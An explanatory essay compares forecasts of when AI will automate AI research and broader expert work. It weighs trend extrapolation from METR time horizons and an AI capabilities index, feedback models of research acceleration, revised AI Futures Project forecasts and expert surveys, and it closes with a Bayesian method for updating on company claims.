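Past predictions put the chance that OpenAI will meet its March 2028 goal anywhere from 17% to 75%, a range too wide to be much use. Forecasters try to narrow it by extending recent trends, modeling how AI speeds up its own development, or asking people who know the field. Forecasts made in late 2026 still ranged from 2027 to the 2040s, partly because the forecasters were predicting different things.

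### What each forecast is about

There is no longer any need to forecast when AI will make discoveries on problems whose answers can be checked, since AI disproved Erdős's unit distance conjecture in May 2026. It is less clear how often AI will succeed. GPT-6 Astra solved 2 of 68 hard Erdős problems, but that figure alone doesn't show whether the success rate is changing.

The most detailed forecasts of open-ended research cover only research on AI. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (2026), Lifland, Halstead and colleagues at the AI Futures Project, which published the "AI 2027" scenario, forecast when a company will have a "Superhuman AI Researcher". Roughly, a company has one when it would rather fire all its human researchers than give up AI and employ the best human team in the world. OpenAI's goal for March 2028 requires only larger research projects with less human input, so the company could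 meet it years before reaching this milestone.

For innovation across fields, Lifland and colleagues forecast "Top-Expert-Dominating AI", which beats top human experts at nearly all tasks and can automate all white-collar work. Such an AI would still need people or robots to run a vaccine trial. Ege Erdil's forecast of full automation presumably includes physical work, so it covers more than innovation.

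Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, collects many of the forecasts that changed in November and adds his own. Linch (2026), in *AI is already massively speeding up AI research*, gives a date for superhuman AI, assuming the recent acceleration was a one-time jump. The table includes both.

| Forecaster and date | Milestone | Forecast | Kind of innovation |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, October 2025 | Automated AI researcher | March 2028 (a goal) | Open-ended research on AI |
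| Lifland and colleagues, November 2026 | Superhuman AI Researcher | Likely in 2027 | Open-ended research on AI |
| Mowshowitz, November 2026 | Superhuman AI Researcher, or something close | Under 50% in 2027; surprising if not by the end of 2028 | Open-ended research on AI |
| Cotra's naive extrapolation, November 2026 | Superintelligence | Within a year | Across fields, mental work |
| Lifland and colleagues, November 2026 | Top-Expert-Dominating AI | 35% to 65% before 2028 | Across fields, mental work |
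| Linch, November 2026 | AI that surpasses humanity in any cognitive field | As early as 2028 or 2029 | Across fields, mental work |
| John Schulman, September 2026 | AI better than the best experts at all cognitive work on a computer | 2029 or 2030 | Across fields, mental work |
| Dwarkesh Patel, November 2026 | Superintelligence | By 2030 | Across fields, mental work |
| Erdil, November 2026 | Full automation | Median of 2040 | Across fields, physical work included |
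| AI Impacts survey, 2023 | Machines do every task better and more cheaply than people | 50% by 2047 | Across fields, physical work included |

Cotra's entry shows what would happen if the acceleration at Anthropic compounded, an extrapolation she calls naive. None of the forecasts covers open-ended research in a single field outside AI, such as finding out why a town's reading results fell.

### Extending the index trend

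The simplest way to forecast is to assume that recent progress will continue. Epoch AI calculates that the record score on its capabilities index has risen by 14 points a year since OpenAI released the first reasoning models in September 2024. Models without reasoning improved by 6 points a year. A gain of 28 points would take two years at the faster rate and nearly five at the slower one.

The pace looks steady, though choosing a different starting model can make it appear to accelerate. GPT-5 scored 150.0 in August 2025 and Claude Fable 5 scored 162.5 in June 2026, a rise of about 15 points a year. Starting instead from GPT-5 Pro, which came out two months after GPT-5 and scored only 0.3 points more, gives a pace of 18 points a year.

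A bigger problem is that nobody knows what score an automated researcher would get on the index. Hong found that even the two top-scoring models fell short of Epoch AI's standard for an employee. The index is therefore useful for estimating how fast AI is improving, but much less so for estimating how much more it must improve to automate research.

### From two days' work to a month's

METR's time horizon, the length of task that AI completes with a 50% success rate, is easier to interpret because it is measured in hours of human work. Estimates of its doubling time have fallen. *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (Greenblatt, 2025) put it at about 210 days historically, 185 days in 2024 and 135 days in 2025. *METR Time Horizons*, an analysis from early 2026, estimated about 3.5 months for models from 2024 and 2025.

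Newer estimates are similar. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* gives METR's own estimate of the doubling time for models since 2023 as 129 days, with a 95% range of 104 to 158. Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, writes that after METR's November update, The Information reported a doubling time of 3.6 months and said GPT-6 Astra could finish tasks that take a person about a work week.

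You can use these figures to estimate when AI will reach a time horizon of one working month, or about 167 hours:

Time needed = doubling time × log₂(target ÷ starting point)

If AI had a time horizon of 16 hours in March 2026, reaching 167 hours would take 3.4 doublings. That is about a year if each doubling takes 105 days, or two years if each takes seven months. The table repeats the calculation starting from Astra's release in September, counting a work week as 40 hours.

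| Starting point | Doubling time | Doublings needed | AI reaches a working month |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 hours, March 2026 | 105 days | 3.4 | March 2027 |
| 16 hours, March 2026 | 7 months | 3.4 | Early 2028 |
| 40 hours, September 2026 | 3.6 months | 2.1 | Spring 2027 |
| 40 hours, September 2026 | 7 months | 2.1 | Late 2027 |

The September figure also gives a rough check on the March forecasts. The fast trend would have reached a little over 50 hours by September and the slow one about 29, so Astra's 40 hours is roughly in the middle.

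The growth could slow. *METR Time Horizons* attributed much of the recent speed to companies rapidly increasing their spending on reinforcement learning, and forecast a slowdown in 2026 or 2027. Such rapid increases can't continue for long once reinforcement learning takes up a large share of a company's computing budget. The 3.6-month figure suggests the slowdown hadn't begun by November.

Growth could also speed up. Todd explains in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that many people expect this because an AI that can plan and correct its mistakes over several weeks should be able to do so over several months. But a programmer who handles two-week tasks well can't necessarily lead a project with a million lines of code.

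Past data can't show whether AI progress will level off. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that a curve that eventually levels off looks just like exponential growth in its early stages. If you fit such a curve before any slowdown appears, tiny changes in the data produce very different estimates of its ceiling.

### What a month-long time horizon would mean

An AI with a one-month time horizon might still be a poor researcher. According to METR's page, GPT-5, which had a time horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes, always succeeded on about a third of the tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. More attempts would help only with the last group. If the same pattern holds at a one-month horizon, there could be many month-long projects that the AI never completes.

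Forecasters also have to decide how long a time horizon AI needs for the capability they are forecasting. In April, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) forecast when there would be an "Automated Coder", meaning AI so useful for programming that a company would rather lay off all its software engineers than stop using it. Daniel Kokotajlo had thought this would require a time horizon of three years at an 80% success rate, but he lowered that to one year because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him. At his estimated doubling time of four months, this change alone brings the date forward by about six months, even if AI improves no faster than before.

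By August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead had become more doubtful about using time horizons this way. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), they wrote that it was unclear whether any finite time horizon would correspond to an Automated Coder. They preferred to extrapolate how much AI speeds up programmers, though that depends on measuring the speed-up correctly.

### When the test runs out of hard tasks

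Extrapolation also needs a reliable starting point, and by early 2026 METR's tests were becoming too easy to provide one. METR warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with that set of tasks. Cotra (2026) noted in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that the estimate for Opus 4.6 was about 12 hours, with a 95% range of 5.3 to 66 hours.

Opus 4.6's range, from 5.3 to 66 hours, spans 3.6 doublings, more than the 3.4 in the whole forecast from 16 hours to a working month. At 105 days per doubling, AI needed about 17 more months to reach a working month if Opus 4.6 was at the bottom of its range, and less than five if it was at the top.

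Estimates for Claude Mythos, the next model, also differed. Todd estimated a time horizon of about 40 hours from its score on Anthropic's index, although the longest task in METR's test was 30 hours. *Over eight months of progress in two* put the time horizon at 87 hours. The difference equals about four months of progress on the fast trend, or eight months on the slow one.

The growth rate of AI time horizons is more reliable than any particular time horizon. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) repeated METR's analysis while allowing for uncertainty in how long people need for each task. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version, but a plausible systematic error could make the time horizons too long or too short by a factor of 2.3. If METR used more skilled people to time the harder tasks, that could also distort the doubling time, but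 ErnestScribbler couldn't test this.

The same proportional increase in how long tasks take people may not always make them harder for AI by the same amount. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) analyzed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that tasks that take people two minutes were almost as hard for AI as tasks that take 30. Progressing from three-minute tasks to 30-minute tasks was therefore much easier for AI than progressing from 30-minute tasks to five-hour tasks, although both are tenfold increases. A trend that includes the shorter tasks could exaggerate how fast AI will progress through longer ones.

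The longer tasks that Kinniment and colleagues added in November should help with the shortage, but they can't extend the trend to work that no one can score automatically.

### The trend on real work

Some of the best evidence against the fast forecasts comes from AI companies' own research. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares time horizons estimated from the capabilities index with AI performance on real tasks inside OpenAI and Google. For the same models at an 80% success rate, the index-based estimates were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's.

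As a similar check, fitting METR's curve to OpenAI's published success rates for two-to-four-hour and four-to-eight-hour tasks gives a 50% time horizon of about 50 minutes in March and 2.2 hours in October. That is a doubling every five months, fairly close to METR's trend. But because the horizon starts much lower, it wouldn't reach a working month until about mid-2029.

At an 80% success rate, the same curves give a time horizon of 13 minutes in March and 16 in October, a doubling time of about 19 months. At that rate, AI would reach a time horizon of one working month around 2041. Those horizons are extrapolated far below the shortest tasks in the data, which take two hours, so 2041 isn't a serious forecast. But it shows how much a date can depend on whether "able to do the work" means succeeding 50% or 80% of the time.

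These figures may be too pessimistic because they count only tasks that agents completed without help. Naam answers the objection that some real tasks are impossible. If 15% were impossible, perhaps because the necessary data doesn't exist, an agent would have to complete 94% of the others to reach an overall success rate of 80%. Anthropic, which may be further ahead, hasn't published comparable data.

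### When AI speeds up its own development

A trend line can miss an acceleration that hasn't shown up in the data yet. Feedback models try to predict one by calculating how better AI speeds up research and brings the next improvement sooner. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, divides the process into three stages:

- More capable AI provides more research labor.
- More labor increases the total research effort, which also depends on chips for experiments.
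- More effort makes AI more capable.

To see when this leads to acceleration, count the progress AI used to make in a year as one step. Suppose an automated researcher is four steps away and AI companies now take six months per step. After each step, the pace changes as follows:

Change in pace = (increase in labor)^*w* ÷ increase in difficulty

Here *w* is how much labor matters relative to chips. Suppose new ideas become twice as hard to find after each step, and labor and chips matter equally, so *w* is 0.5. Hiring and new chips, which the calculation leaves out, would speed up progress in every row.

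| Increase in research labor after each step | Change in pace | Time for four steps |
|---|---|---|
| 2.25 times | 25% slower | 39 months |
| 4 times | None | 24 months |
| 9 times | 50% faster | 14 months |
| 16 times | Twice as fast | 11 months |

Whether progress accelerates depends on the assumption about diminishing returns. If ideas become three times as hard to find after each step, a ninefold increase in labor only keeps the pace constant, and the four steps take 24 months. A shortage of chips has a similar effect. If *w* is 0.3, the four steps take 25 months instead of 14 with the same ninefold increase.

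The evidence from Anthropic is close to the line between progress speeding up and slowing down. Cotra thinks AI may have made the company's researchers about ten times as productive, and Davidson estimates that the index rose by about two years' worth of progress over the same period. If each year's worth is one step, productivity rose about 3.2 times per step. Progress then slows by 11% per step if ideas become twice as hard to find each time, but speeds up by 19% if they become only 1.5 times as hard. Nobody has measured the difficulty precisely enough to tell which is right.

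Davidson reaches a similar conclusion by a different route. He now thinks better AI adds much more research labor than he had expected, though he has changed his mind less about how much chips limit progress. METR found that progress sped up without faster growth in training computing power, which is evidence against the view that extra labor barely helps. But a shortage of chips for experiments could still limit progress to several times today's pace, and some useful methods may work only in larger models. Overall, he thinks the outcome "could still go either way".

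He also separates two questions that people often combine: how soon AI will automate AI research, and whether progress will keep accelerating afterward. You could be confident that AI will automate this research in 2028 and still doubt that an intelligence explosion will follow.

### Why the AI 2027 authors shortened their forecasts

Lifland and colleagues used several methods in November, and most of them pointed to 2027.

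| Method | Date of a Superhuman AI Researcher |
|---|---|
| Extend the recent improvement in AI's research judgment | July or September 2027 |
| Extend the speed-up that researchers report from AI | Mid-2028 |
| Extend the share of Anthropic's research tasks at each level of automation | Late 2027 |
| Extend the growth in how much each index point speeds up research | July or December 2027 |
| Use their feedback model, keeping only the runs that match METR's estimate for November | February 2027 |

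The agreement among these results is weaker evidence than it seems, because several of them rely on the same information about Anthropic. METR's audit influenced the forecasters most, and they take it to mean that AI has made progress 1.7 times as fast. Less than three months earlier, in their most aggressive forecast, they had put the chance of a speed-up that large by November at less than 4%.

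So either Lifland and colleagues' model was badly wrong or METR's estimate is too high. Suppose an audit would produce such a high figure 70% of the time if AI had really caused that much acceleration, and 10% of the time if it hadn't. The audit would then raise the probability of that acceleration from 4% to only 23%. Lifland and colleagues instead conclude that the model was wrong, although they haven't settled on a reason. They may well be right, but then the model's date of February 2027 doesn't deserve much weight.

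The AI Futures Project has changed its forecasts several times this year, in both directions on some questions. In February, it calculated that progress was at about 65% of the pace in "AI 2027". At that rate, the scenario's rise from automated coding to superintelligence would take place between late 2027 and mid-2029. In April, Kokotajlo moved his median for an Automated Coder from late 2029 to mid-2028. The August update changed little. It is sensible to revise a forecast on new evidence, but a date that has moved by more than a year in a few months could easily move that far again.

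Tadepalli (2026), in *I don’t expect superintelligence in 2027*, thinks forecasters have reacted too strongly. METR's audit didn't rule out faster growth in computing power for experiments as a cause of Anthropic's acceleration. Tadepalli calculates that doubling the usual growth rate of that computing power would have made progress 1.24 times as fast without any extra help from AI. A company whose researchers become more productive also has a good reason to give them more chips.

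He also questions how much AI speeds up the researchers. He calculates that if it made each of them seven times as fast, Anthropic should prefer losing 98% of its researchers to losing its best models. OpenAI's researchers said they would give up 40% of their team rather than go back from the newest models to GPT-5.2, and he converts this to a speed-up of about 1.3 times. But GPT-5.2 was already useful, so their answers leave out some of AI's benefit, and they work for a different company. The comparison is a good reason to doubt a sevenfold speed-up, but not to assume that the true figure is 1.3.

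### Surveys, panels and prediction sites

Experts can consider things that are hard to put into a model, such as whether a company will manage its researchers well, but their forecasts go out of date quickly. The 2023 AI Impacts survey, for example, predates reasoning models and nearly all the AI discoveries in mathematics.

Even recent forecasts by specialists can be too cautious. In January 2026, Cotra predicted the longest time horizon that METR would have measured by the end of the year. The best model's horizon was then about five hours, and the long-run trend implied somewhat less than 20 by year's end. She chose a median of 24 hours, in case the recent faster growth was real, and gave a 20% chance that the result would be above about 40. GPT-6 Astra seems to have reached roughly 40 hours by November. Forecasts should include a range because, as in this case, a wide enough range can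 be useful even when the median is too low.

Prediction sites combine many people's forecasts and update the result as those people change their minds. The forecast date applies only to the event defined in the site's written rules for settling the question. If a question about "general AI" counts a system that passes four particular tests, the date is when forecasters expect a system to pass them. That system might still be unable to run a research project. Combined forecasts can also miss a sudden advance.

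Combining forecasts can hide disagreement too. Suppose half of a group expects an automated researcher in 2028 and the other half expects it in 2042. Their average is 2035, a year that nobody in the group thinks is likely.

### Why the dates are so far apart

Opinions may divide like that because of an expected slowdown in the growth of computing power. *METR Time Horizons* argues that companies can't keep increasing their computing power as fast as they do now for long after 2030, because it would cost trillions of dollars. If AI hasn't reached the milestone by then, progress slows and the wait could be much longer. Two people who disagree slightly about how hard the problem is could therefore have median forecasts ten years apart.

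They might also disagree about what happens once AI can do AI research. Lifland and colleagues expect AI to then improve quickly at other work too. Tadepalli points out that METR's audit doesn't cover this, because it looks only at progress in AI. An AI that designs better models might still need data that doesn't exist yet, such as the results of vaccine trials.

Most of the gap between 2027 and 2040 in the table exists because the forecasts are for different milestones. A person could consistently expect a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2028 and full automation in 2040 if they think robots and factories will take another 12 years.

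Forecasters may also assume different policies. Lifland and colleagues assume in their forecast that nobody deliberately slows AI development substantially. If you see a 60% chance of reaching a milestone by a certain date without a slowdown, and a 25% chance of a slowdown long enough to prevent it, your overall estimate should be 75% of 60%, or 45%.

### From a base rate to a range of dates

To weigh a company's new claim, a reader can identify the milestone it concerns, then apply the claim's likelihood ratio to both ends of their starting range for the probability that the milestone has been reached. For example, OpenAI might say in March 2028 that it has an automated AI researcher. If the company was eager to make the claim, the likelihood ratio might be 1.6, which would change a range of 17% to 75% into 25% to 83%. If an independent test with a ratio of 9.5 confirmed the claim, the original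 range would become 66% to 97%. The test would narrow the range from 58 percentage points to 31, while the claim alone would leave it about as wide as before.

When a forecast covers a range of dates, it helps to give a probability to each of several possible futures and estimate how likely the new evidence would be in each. The table does this for AI that can carry out whole AI research projects. The starting probabilities are only examples. The three pieces of evidence are a company's claim in 2027 that AI does most of its research, a test that year in which AI produces acceptable papers in half of ten shadow evaluations, and a proof of another famous conjecture.

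| Possible future | Starting estimate | After the claim | After the test | After the proof |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feedback speeds up progress; AI succeeds in 2027 or 2028 | 25% | 29% | 63% | 25% |
| The trend continues; AI succeeds between 2029 and 2031 | 45% | 47% | 34% | 46% |
| Poor judgment or slow experiments cause delays; AI succeeds in 2032 or later | 30% | 24% | 3% | 29% |

These results assume a 90%, 80% and 60% chance that the company would make the claim in the three futures, from top to bottom. For the test, the probabilities are 50%, 15% and 2%. A new proof would barely change the estimates because it would be 90% to 95% likely in all three futures. Even people who think poor research judgment is holding AI back expect it to keep proving theorems.

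The same method can also raise your estimate of the probability of a long wait. If AI still fails nearly all such evaluations at the end of 2027, the first row should lose most of its probability, even if many companies have announced progress by then.

Cotra, Linch, and Lifland and colleagues published their November forecasts in response to METR's audit, so the forecasts aren't three more pieces of evidence for anyone who has already taken the audit into account. A similar audit at OpenAI or Google DeepMind would be new evidence, especially if the company let METR publish more of it.
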